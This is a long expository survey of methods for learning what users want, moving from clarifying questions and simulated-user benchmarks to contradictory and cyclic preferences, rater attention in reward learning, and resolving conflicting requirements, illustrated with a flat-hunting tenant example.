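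Rules express poorly how much someone would give up on one attribute to gain on another. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a numerical utility function like the one for the flats. The function is a weighted sum of scores on considerations such as risk tolerance, and the system keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. Users can compare two investment portfolios, say which of two considerations matters more, state a rule or write freely. A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it, while a soft rule only lowers the scores of those that do. The system can also add a consideration that comes up during the conversation.

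A language model scores what a user's free-form remark implies about each consideration, and GUIDE converts the scores into likelihoods. If the tenant says "I can't stand commuting", the system might treat the remark as four times as likely from a tenant with w = 0.2 as from one with w = 0.8, and twice as likely from one with w = 0.5 as from one with w = 0.8. If the three weights were equally likely at first, their probabilities become 0.57 for w = 0.2, 0.29 for w = 0.5 and 0.14 for w = 0.8. Conveniently, the answer to "A or B?" can then update the same three probabilities. But the ratios come from a language model's reading of the remark, and nobody has measured how often tenants with different weights say such things.

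Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five types of simulated investor, who had 75 portfolios to choose from. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier systems. After five questions, GUIDE's average regret was down to 0.04. Its early lead came partly from a survey of real investors, which gave it a better starting point.

In longer conversations, GUIDE's regret sometimes rose again. For two of the five simulated investors, a version that asked only for comparisons ended with lower regret than the full system. GUIDE chooses questions mainly by information gain, and Tiwari and colleagues think that a late question of a different type can seem informative but make accurate weights less accurate. They recommend the full system when only a few questions are possible. The investors' true utility functions were also weighted sums, so the test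 doesn't show how well GUIDE would work for someone whose preferences can't be written that way.

GUIDE calculates which question to ask. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2025) trains a language model to ask good questions without such a calculation. The researchers start with complete written profiles of film viewers and sort each one from general facts, such as favourite genres, to specific ones, such as favourite directors. A large model writes questions that the profile answers. The researchers then remove the answers step by step, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each step provides a training example, from which a smaller model learns to read what is left of the profile and ask the question that would restore what was just removed. Given an empty profile,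 the trained model asks about genres first, then about directors, humour and special effects.

With simulated viewers and up to ten questions, training raised the overlap in wording between the recovered profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68. Like information gain, this score does not measure whether a fact would change the recommendation. A language model had inferred the true profiles from viewers' ratings.

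### Helping people decide what they think

A person who has never considered a question may have no answer for a system to discover. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) cite psychological research showing that people often work out their preferences only when a new situation makes them think. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, is meant to help them do so.

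In the first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a character who picks apples in a simple computer game, where each character owns an orchard. The system showed each person a varied set of behaviours, and the person explained which were respectful and why. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider. After responding, the person could revise their explanations. Finally, the system asked about the behaviour it was least sure how to classify, and used the whole conversation to judge new behaviours.

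This dialogue reached 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected explanations but made no guesses or suggestions. In a second study, with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger, accuracy rose from 53% to 65%.

The conversations took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Labelling 30 scenarios without any discussion would have taken seven or eight minutes, judging by how fast participants worked afterwards. For respect, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 59%, which was below the dialogue system, so the conversation was worth the extra time. For the car dilemmas, the same method reached 79%, well above the dialogue system. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model might perform better with the same conversation.

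The interviews showed that the system's suggestions had changed some participants' definitions of respect. Seven of the 21 revised their explanations. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, but it could also be the effect of a leading question. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so part of the gain may have come from people adopting features the system suggested. Asking them again a week later would help show whether they stood by their new definitions.

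Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's questions shifted people's views. For each test question, the share of people who answered yes was broadly similar whether they had talked to the model or written their own prompt. This is evidence that the model didn't push people's answers in one direction. The comparison would miss shifts that cancel out, such as if the model persuaded ten people that stealing bread was acceptable and ten others that it was not.

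The wording of a question can also make one answer seem more respectable than another. In the CLIPR study, the system asked a participant to choose between "healthier options like fruit, or indulgent ones like cookies". Someone who mostly eats cookies may be reluctant to say so. People also often answer questions they have no view on. A tenant asked to choose between east-facing and west-facing windows may pick one to be polite, and a system like CLIPR could turn that answer into a permanent rule. As with raters, offering a "no preference" option and repeating the question would catch some of these mistakes.

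### Incomplete, vague and changing software requirements

Software is a useful test of clarification because researchers can run the finished program and see whether it does what the client wanted. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then has to write the software without further help. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67% of the tasks.

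For two of the other models, the researchers also measured the pass rate without any questions and with the full requirements supplied at the start:

| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions made a very large difference, but recovered only 62% of the possible improvement for the first model and 52% for the second. The agents also did not always understand the answers they received. When the researchers quizzed them about requirements that the client had fully explained, they got 3% to 6% of the answers wrong, depending on the model.

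The simulated client knows every requirement from the start, but a real client may not. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, and some clients may not have thought of them earlier.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, test how models cope with less helpful clients. Their benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks involving games, small applications and websites. In each task, the model gets a request about ten words long and must produce a document that covers an average of 193 requirements. A language model plays three types of user, based on recorded conversations between developers and coding agents: one who answers precisely, one who is vague, and one who keeps changing the requirements. The document gets 1 for each requirement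 it covers, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it contradicts, and the final score is the average of these values.

Across six models, the average score was 0.61 with the precise user, 0.43 with the vague one and 0.44 with the one who changed their mind, compared with 0.21 when the models could not ask questions. Asking questions also improved the finished software. On the website tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol working as a coding agent scored 0.27 from the short request alone, 0.38 from a document written without questioning the user, and 0.66 from one written after questioning the user. Some of the improvement therefore came from planning before coding.

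The models that asked the most productive questions did not write the best documents. A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions uncovered at least one requirement, the highest share of any model, but its documents scored only 0.36. Only a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions did so, the lowest share, but its documents scored 0.73. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the simulated users, which may have helped it understand their answers, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because it also wrote the best documents when no questions were allowed.

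### Users who never lose patience

GPT-5.6 Sol typically questioned the simulated vague user for 14 or 15 rounds, and only 8% of its questions uncovered a requirement. Many real people would have given up. Even methods that penalise questions can set the penalty too low. On ADAPT, REVOIR's penalty was 0.0005 per question, so a question was worth asking if it was expected to raise the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose this figure because the methods they compared REVOIR with did not penalise questions at all.

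*τ*-bench is a test in which agents help customers with practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran it with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites studies in which role-playing language models wrote more predictable and better-organised messages than people.

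The success rates of REVOIR, GUIDE and the coding agents are therefore probably higher than they would be with real users. Comparisons between methods may be more reliable, but a patient user who always answers helpfully favours methods that ask many questions. This makes the gains from questioning on the software benchmarks less certain, while REVOIR's result on ADAPT is more convincing because it did better while asking less.

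Giving simulated users different personalities, as Chen and colleagues did, makes them less uniformly helpful. Two people who read 180 of the conversations without knowing which personality the model had been given identified it correctly 96% of the time. This confirms that the three types behave differently, but only a study with real clients could show whether real vague clients behave like the simulated vague client.

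## When a person's answers contradict one another

Suppose the tenant says that flat A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If utility is w times cheapness plus (1 − w) times closeness, the first answer requires w to be above 0.57, the second above 0.41, and the third below 0.48. No weight satisfies all three, and no other utility function can fit them either, because the answers form a cycle. The designer still has to recommend a flat, and the right one depends on why the tenant gave these answers.

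### How often people contradict themselves

When people face the same risky choices more than once, they answer consistently 75–85% of the time, according to a figure Chen and Liu cite. If every answer has the same chance of being a slip, independently of the others, people slip on 8–15% of questions. Someone with a clear ranking of three options who compares all three pairs would then produce a cycle between 7% and 13% of the time. An occasional cycle is therefore not evidence of anything more than carelessness.

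Longer interviews contain more contradictions. In *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando asked 128 potential car buyers in Portugal 14 questions each. Every question offered three cars, described by price, range, fuel cost and emissions. The researchers excluded eight people who chose a car that was clearly inferior to another on the list. Of the other 120, only 43 gave answers that an additive utility function could reproduce exactly. Another 68 reversed themselves, choosing one car over another in one question and doing the opposite in a later one. The remaining nine had more complicated patterns that might fit a function in which the attributes interact.

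Some of the reversals followed a pattern. In one common case, 15% of the buyers chose a €27,000 car over a €24,000 car when the third car on the list cost much more, but chose the €24,000 car when the €27,000 car was the most expensive of the three. Dias and colleagues think people were reluctant to pick the most expensive car on any list.

### Treating contradictions as slips

Some older methods for learning from behaviour assume that one utility function can explain everything a person does. When the person's choices are inconsistent, these methods may find only a trivial function, such as one that gives every outcome the same value. *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) instead treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. It presents two algorithms. One analyses all the choices together,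 and the other updates its estimate as new choices arrive, which suits someone whose preferences change over time. In Nielsen and Jensen's tests, the estimates approached the true function even with very few observations.

The logistic response model makes the same assumption. Suppose the designer starts with three equally likely weights, sets β = 10, and hears the tenant's cycle:

| w | Chance of "A over B" | Chance of "B over C" | Chance of "C over A" | Belief after all three |
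|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The designer becomes fairly sure that w is 0.5 and recommends B. At that weight the three flats are almost equally good, so slips are likely and a cycle is unsurprising. Under this model, a contradiction is evidence that the tenant hardly minds which flat they get.

Repeating the questions tests this interpretation. A tenant with w = 0.5 would say "A over B" only 38% of the time, so the chance of hearing it ten times out of ten is about 1 in 17,000. If a tenant says it every time, they aren't wavering and the model is wrong. The designer has to check for this misfit, because if the tenant repeats the whole cycle ten times, applying Bayes' rule alone raises the belief in w = 0.5 to almost 100%.

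If the errors are random, more answers will reduce their effect. Chen and Liu estimate the utility of N sums of money from K choices between lotteries, and the random part of their error bound shrinks in proportion to √(N/K). Halving it therefore takes four times as many choices. The lotteries also have to differ, because asking about the same pair again reveals nothing about the other sums. Chen and Liu also require the utility curve to rise with money and never get steeper, which rules out many of the odd shapes that random errors would otherwise produce. This improves the estimate for cautious investors, but it would hide the preference of an investor who enjoys risk.

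### Dropping or bending the fewest answers

A designer who doesn't want to assume anything about probabilities can look for the smallest change that makes the answers consistent. One way is to discard as few answers as possible:

| Answer discarded | Weights that fit the other two | Flat recommended |
|---|---|---|
| "A over B" | 0.41 to 0.48 | B |
| "B over C" | None | – |
| "C over A" | Above 0.57 | A |

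Discarding either of the two answers removes the contradiction, but the choice of which to discard leads to different flats. The rule assumes that most answers are right, which isn't enough to determine which of these two is wrong.

Dias and colleagues keep every answer but allow each one to be bent. For each stated preference of x over y, their method adds an error z, which cannot be negative, such that

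u(x) − u(y) + z ≥ 0.001.

It then finds the additive utility function with the smallest total error. This is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. For the tenant's cycle, the best weight is about 0.48. A and C then tie at 0.54 and B scores 0.60, so the method recommends B and overrides the tenant's answer "A over B" by 0.06.

The total error can be small even when a buyer's answers contradict each other. If a buyer chooses one car over another and later reverses the choice, the method can give the two cars equal utility, for a total error of just 0.002. A third of the buyers had exactly this error. Some may have been almost indifferent between the two cars, but others may have had a firm preference each time and changed it because of the third car on the list.

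Usually, many utility functions share the smallest error, and some are extreme, for example putting all the weight on price. Dias and colleagues therefore added a second step to look for a function that gives every attribute some influence. They tested the results against each buyer's ranking of six realistic vehicles, which the buyer made later with an interviewer's help. The second step cut the average error against these rankings from 0.097 to 0.044, but it reproduced a buyer's whole ranking in only three of 120 cases.

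The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses the size of the contradiction to decide whether the answers are good enough to use. The user says how many times better each option is than each of the others. If A is twice as good as B, and B twice as good as C, A should be four times as good as C. With three options, let t be the ratio the user states for A and C divided by the ratio the other two answers imply. The consistency index is then

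CI = (t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3) − 2)/2.

The consistency ratio is the consistency index divided by 0.58, roughly the index's average for random answers. By convention, the analyst accepts a ratio of up to 0.10 and asks the user to reconsider their answers if it is higher.

| A compared with B | B compared with C | A compared with C | Consistency ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Accept |
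| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.14 | Reconsider |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.03 | Accept |

The second user fails despite having a clear ranking of A, B and C, while the third has a cycle but passes because each preference in it is slight. This makes sense if the analyst wants reliable ratios and regards a mild cycle as a near tie, but a passing score doesn't show that the answers fit any ranking. A user who has to keep revising their answers may also learn to supply numbers that pass without thinking any harder about the flats.

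### Looking for the reason

A contradiction may disappear once the designer knows when the tenant gave each answer. At the end of the month, when money is short, the tenant ranks the flats A, B, C. In an ordinary week the ranking is B, C, A, and during a busy spell at the office it is C, A, B. A designer who asks "A or B?" at the end of the month, "B or C?" in an ordinary week and "A or C?" in a busy one will be told that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each ranking is consistent. The designer can resolve this by learning a separate utility function for each circumstance and weighting them by how often each circumstance occurs. This requires knowing which circumstances matter and collecting enough answers in each.

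If nobody recorded the circumstances, a designer can try to infer several hidden rankings from repeated choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this for seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Their work is relevant because language models now often stand in for human raters. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

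Chawla and colleagues first tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such patterns. Suppose each item has one score and errors are independent and of the same kind. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must then beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every model tested broke this rule more than chance would explain. A mixture of several rankings, each used with some probability, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

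These models may not hold several sets of values, because a mixture of rankings can evidently fit different patterns of error as well as different values. Some of the models also seemed to need several rankings to compare the populations of US cities, where there is only one right answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the estimate was nearly five.

When a known bias causes the contradiction, the designer can include that bias in the response model. Suppose a buyer's utility for the €27,000 car is 0.02 higher than for the €24,000 one, but they mark down the most expensive car on any list by 0.05. Both answers then follow from one utility function, which the designer can recover by allowing for the markdown. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman apply this approach to sequences of actions. They infer preferences by working backwards from actions through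 a model of planning, without the usual requirement that the planner be nearly optimal.

*Utility Extraction*, by Costanza R, describes a related proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who attribute some inconsistent choices to habits that override deliberate judgement. A designer who accepted this would discount habitual choices instead of averaging them with deliberate ones. In both cases, as with loss aversion, someone has to decide whether the person would want the effect removed.

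The person may be able to resolve the contradiction. The designer could show the tenant all three answers and ask which one to withdraw, or repeat only "A or B?" and "A or C?", since withdrawing "B over C" would not help. In the car study, the interviewers worked through a second set of questions with each buyer, showed them the resulting ranking and let them change any part of it. Dias and colleagues treat this final ranking as close to the buyer's real preferences because the buyer had thought harder by then. They also mention a 1990 study in which people reviewed their answers over two days and often ended up far from their first intuitions. More reflection probably corrects slips and misunderstandings, but it also gives the procedure more chance to influence the result.

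### The cycle test

With many answers to each question, a designer can check whether any set of scores could fit them. The log odds of choosing x over y are log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing x. In the Bradley-Terry model, they equal u(x) − u(y). Adding them up around a cycle gives

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0.

Scores can therefore fit exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, which is the rule that odds must multiply, written with logarithms. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that this condition is also sufficient if the comparisons link all the options. One option's score is set to zero, and each other option's score is the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons linking the two. All chains give the same score because every cycle sums to zero.

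The test of whether any set of scores fits the choices can fail even when nobody has cyclic preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, then the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They would have to sum to 0 for scores to fit exactly, so no scores do, even though the majority choice in every pair agrees with the ranking A, B, C.

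### How limited attention can reverse a ranking

Xing suggests that such mismatches can arise because people give some comparisons more attention than others. In his model,

log odds = default + attention × true difference in utility.

The default covers influences such as the order in which the options appear. Attention is a number that can vary from pair to pair. If people split evenly between two replies, the replies might be equally good, or one might contain a serious mistake that few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model gives the two replies similar scores in both cases.

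If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the only effect is to stretch or shrink all the scores. Uneven attention is more harmful. Suppose the true utilities of replies A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters study B and C carefully but rush the other two comparisons. Let e be a small positive number:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Difference after fitting |
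|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | −2e/3 |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 8e/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 10e/3 |

All the log odds are positive, so the majority is right about every pair. But their sum around the cycle is e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores fit exactly. For small e and equal numbers of each comparison, fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to minimising the squared errors. With C's score set to 0, and a and b as the scores of A and B, the quantity to minimise is

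(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e. The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, so B ranks first.

With e = 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 88% of the time, so its average win rate is 64%. B comes first because it gets too much credit for its easy win over C, which the raters happened to examine closely. More data in the same proportions would not help, but for small e, A would come first if the developer collected more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

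Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate utility from attention and defaults. For any utilities, some combination of defaults will reproduce the data exactly. Even when the developer knows how attentive the raters were, the number of answers needed to tell which of two replies is better grows with 1/(attention × difference)², so halving the attention quadruples the number. Low attention also causes problems for systems that prefer questions with evenly split answers. If the answers split evenly because raters cannot see the difference between the replies, each answer is random and gives no information about utility.

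Response times might help to distinguish options that are nearly equal from options whose difference the rater has not noticed. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Which bar was closer could be inferred from their choices, but the size of the difference was easier to infer from their speed. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, the participants could see both bars, and the task involved no personal preferences. A rater who overlooks a mistake in a fluent medical answer might choose quickly and confidently, so the result may not apply to the cases that worry Xing most.

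### Cycles in real votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing took 57,477 of these comparisons, removed the ties and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. He then split the variation in the log odds into a part that scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that they could not.

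The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation. If a single set of scores were correct, random variation in the votes would produce a cyclic part of 2.5% on average, and it would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So no single set of scores fits these votes, but the misfit is small. After removing random variation, Xing estimates that using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakens the evidence for a misfit, raising the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06.

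The votes don't show that limited attention is the cause. They come from many people and many kinds of prompt, and disagreement between raters can create cycles even when each rater is consistent. The estimated excess was largest for coding, where Xing expects replies to be hardest to judge, but there was none for mathematics, where mistakes can be just as hard to spot. Both findings are uncertain because each category had few votes.

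### Doing without a single utility function

All the treatments so far look for one or more utility functions, but there may be none to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. A tenant might be unable to rank A against C because low rent and time with their children are too different to weigh against each other.

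Being unable to rank two options is not the same as finding them equally good. If the tenant found A and C equally good, cutting A's rent by £10 would make them choose A. If they still can't decide after the cut, their preferences are incomplete.

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The tenant prefers x to y only if every function in the set gives x the higher number. Suppose the set contains the functions for every w from 0.3 to 0.7. In each of the three pairs of flats, neither flat then gets the higher number from every function, so the tenant prefers neither. A tenant who has to choose anyway may pick arbitrarily each time, and can easily produce the cycle that began this discussion. The designer would then be trying to explain three choices the tenant made without a preference.

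Regret-based methods also use a set of utility functions, but their set represents what the designer doesn't know, and each answer shrinks it. If the set represents the tenant's own unresolved values, further questions may only produce more arbitrary choices. It would be better to let the tenant say "I can't choose between them" and then show the remaining flats and the differences that matter, instead of recommending one.

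The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they can leave people worse off for no gain. If A+ is flat A after the £10 cut, the tenant could swap A+ for C and then C for A, since they have no preference between the flats in either swap. They would end up with a flat they consider strictly worse than the one they started with. But they can avoid this by refusing any swap that leaves them with something worse than an option they have already given up. The argument therefore gives them more reason to keep track of past options than to adopt a utility function.

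Developers of language models can instead use a general preference model, which takes two replies and predicts the probability that people will prefer the first, without scoring each reply separately. It can therefore represent cycles. Reinforcement learning normally needs a score to maximise, so Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy whose replies are preferred to those of any other policy at least half the time.

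If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, Nash learning's solution is to give each reply a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. A chatbot can vary its replies, but a tenant who wanted advice on a flat would learn little from a random choice among the three. Nash learning does better in the example where uneven attention put B first, because A wins a majority against both other replies and the best policy therefore always gives A.

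Nash learning's success in such cases depends on the majorities being right. Xing points out that even a perfect model of people's choices does not show what they would choose if they noticed everything relevant. If most raters miss a mistake in a fluent reply, Nash learning will favour that reply. Like other methods that count only wins, it also ignores how much people care.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

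Stuart Armstrong accepts that people don't have a consistent utility function and proposes to build them one. He gives two reasons in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). First, people with inconsistent preferences lose things they value for no benefit. Second, preferences under pressure to become consistent will drift, possibly in a bad direction, while a utility function is more stable.

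Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, so Armstrong locates preferences in people's mental models. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film imagines the evening with and without the friend and judges one to be better. Armstrong calls this judgement a partial preference, because it compares two situations that differ in one respect and leaves out the rest of the world. Treating these judgements as the person's real preferences is itself a normative assumption.

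The proposal combines many partial preferences, each weighted by its strength. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, so that none is sacrificed too much. People also have preferences about their preferences, or meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These can raise or lower the weights of other preferences and can override the default rules.

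This could resolve the cycle in the flats example. Suppose the tenant's three partial preferences each have a weight of 3, and the designer chooses the utilities whose differences match the weights with the smallest squared error. The three preferences cancel out, and all the flats get 0. Now suppose the tenant also wishes that worries about money had less influence on where they live. "A over B" is based on A's low rent, so this meta-preference reduces its weight to 1. The same calculation then gives B 0.67, C 0 and A −0.67. The tenant's view of their motives breaks the tie, which a method that used only their choices could not have done.

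*Full toy model for preference learning* works through a longer example in which a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's direct comparison of two bins implies one difference in utility, and its comparisons of each bin with the floor imply another. The method assigns a value between the two. A meta-preference for treating red cubes and blue eggs symmetrically then moves their weights closer together.

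In the example, the robot dislikes seeing a blue egg move along the conveyor belt but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. The method fills in the missing preference by giving the two groups of situations the same average utility. It therefore assigns a positive value to an egg in some positions on the belt, although intuitively no position there should be better than the floor. The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter happens to remove these odd values.

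Armstrong considers gaps in a person's preferences a much harder problem than contradictions. Two preferences are rarely exact opposites, so a weighted sum can usually serve as a compromise. With a gap, no existing preference covers the situation. For example, if an elected leader starts to act like a dictator, people may not know whether to resist a tyrant or wait for the next election, because they have never considered that situation.

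A well-known alternative is reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their preferences until these agree with one another and with their meta-preferences. Armstrong objects that very simple preferences reach this state most easily, so many different people could lose most of what they originally cared about and end up wanting the same few things. His own method tries to keep as much of the original preferences as possible, but it needs many default rules that somebody has to choose. Different defaults can produce different utility functions from the same partial preferences. Unless the person has a meta-preference about the defaults, asking them more questions will not show which function is right.

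## When the stated requirements cannot all be met

A tenant whose answers are consistent may still ask for a flat that isn't there. Suppose the tenant wants a rent of at most £1,200 a month, a commute of at most 20 minutes and two bedrooms, and three flats are available:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Bedrooms | Demand it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | £1,300 | 15 minutes | Two | Rent |
| Q | £1,150 | 35 minutes | Two | Commute |
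| R | £1,100 | 18 minutes | One | Bedrooms |

For any two of the demands, some flat meets both, but no flat meets all three, so a designer who checked the demands in pairs would miss the conflict. Unlike contradictory comparisons, the three demands still fit many utility functions.

### Finding the smallest conflict

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of demands and either finds an option that meets them all or proves that there is none. Learning only that there is none is little help to someone who has made 30 demands. A more useful answer is a minimal conflicting set, which is a group of demands that no option can meet together, but where dropping any one would make it possible to meet the others in the set.

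A solver can find one by removing demands in turn. Suppose the tenant also wants a landlord who accepts cats, and all three landlords do:

1. Without the demand about cats, there is still no flat that meets the other three. The conflict doesn't depend on cats, so the solver leaves that demand out.
2. Without the rent limit, P meets the remaining demands. The rent limit is part of the conflict, so the solver puts it back.
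3. Without the commute limit, Q meets the remaining demands, so the solver puts the commute limit back.
4. Without the second bedroom, R meets the remaining demands, so the solver puts the bedroom back.

The conflict therefore consists of the rent limit, the commute limit and the second bedroom.

A long list of demands can contain several minimal conflicts, and the order in which demands are removed determines which one the solver finds. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) lets users say which demands matter more, then searches for conflicts that contain the most important ones. It splits the list into blocks, which is much faster than testing one demand at a time.

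Suppose the tenant also demands a garden, which only R has. The original conflict remains, and there is now a second minimal conflict, because no flat has both a garden and two bedrooms. A tenant who is told only about the second may give up the garden, then learn that there is still no suitable flat. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, compare reporting a single conflict to pointing at one hole to explain why a sieve doesn't hold water.

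They also define minimal repairs. A repair is a set of demands whose removal makes the rest possible, and it is minimal if it removes nothing unnecessarily. With the garden included, the tenant's demands have these conflicts and repairs:

| Minimal conflicts | Minimal repairs |
|---|---|
| Bedrooms, garden | Drop bedrooms (R) |
| Rent, commute, bedrooms | Drop rent and garden (P) |
| | Drop commute and garden (Q) |

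Every repair has to include at least one demand from each conflict, since any conflict left whole would still rule out every flat. Liffiton and Sakallah's program uses this relationship in reverse, by finding the repairs first. It gives each demand an on/off switch and uses a solver to find every way to satisfy the rest with one demand off, then with two off, and so on, skipping any that contain a repair it has already found. It then works out the conflicts from the repairs. Each conflict includes at least one demand from every repair, and removing any demand from it would leave some repair unrepresented. Starting with the repairs is worthwhile because it is generally easier for a solver to produce a solution than to prove that there isn't one.

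The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of demands, so listing them all is not always practical. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) recommends looking for the smallest conflict, since a short explanation is easier to understand, but warns that finding it takes a lot of computation. But in the garden example, the smallest conflict is the one that could lead the tenant to give up the garden for nothing.

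### Choosing what to give up

The solver can tell the tenant that dropping any one of the three original demands would be enough, but not which one to drop. The choice depends on the method:

| Method | Flat chosen |
|---|---|
| Break as few demands as possible | P, Q and R tie |
| Change a limit by the smallest percentage | P |
| Penalties of £1 per extra pound of rent, £8 per extra minute and £200 per missing bedroom | P |
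| The same penalties, but £5 per extra minute | Q |
| Strict priorities: rent, then bedrooms, then commute | Q |
| Strict priorities: rent, then commute, then bedrooms | R |
| Ask the tenant | The tenant's choice |

Which change is smallest depends on how pounds, minutes and bedrooms are compared. By percentage, P needs the smallest change, because its rent is 8% over the limit, while Q's commute is 75% over and R has 50% too few bedrooms. But the tenant could have stated the same rent limit as having at least £150 left from a budget of £1,350. P would then fall short by £100, or 67%, and R would need the smallest change. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most repair methods concentrate on minimal adjustments and often overlook the user's preferences.

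Weighted penalties make the exchange rates explicit. With the first set of penalties in the table, the total penalty is 100 for P, 15 × 8 = 120 for Q and 200 for R. The choice between P and Q switches when the penalty for an extra minute is equivalent to about £6.67. A designer who already has a utility function for the tenant can take these rates from it, but otherwise choosing the penalties amounts to guessing that function.

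Penalties also ignore how far an option falls within a limit. Suppose a minute of commuting is worth £7 a month to the tenant. Q's penalty is then 105 for a commute 15 minutes over the limit, and P's is 100 for its extra rent, so P ranks higher. But Q's rent is £150 lower than P's, while P's commute is 20 minutes shorter, which is worth only £140, so the tenant would be better off with Q. The tenant probably chose £1,200 and 20 minutes because they were round numbers, and counting only what lies beyond them gives them too much weight.

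Strict priorities satisfy the most important demand first, then the next most important, and so on. Since any two of the tenant's demands can be met, this method always sacrifices whichever comes last. It also ignores how narrowly a demand is missed, so with rent first, a flat at £1,201 with two bedrooms and a ten-minute commute would lose to Q. This is right for a demand that cannot be relaxed, such as step-free access for someone who uses a wheelchair, but few people mean a rent limit so literally. Priorities may also not form a single order. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that the priorities language models give to different instructions can change with the context and can form cycles.

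Asking avoids guesswork, and the question can describe the actual choice: "Would you rather pay £100 more, travel 15 minutes longer or do without the second bedroom?" As with swing weights, stating the amounts makes this better than asking "Which demand matters most?" The reply may also reveal why the tenant made a demand. If they wanted the second bedroom only for a desk, and R has a large living room, R may suit them after all.

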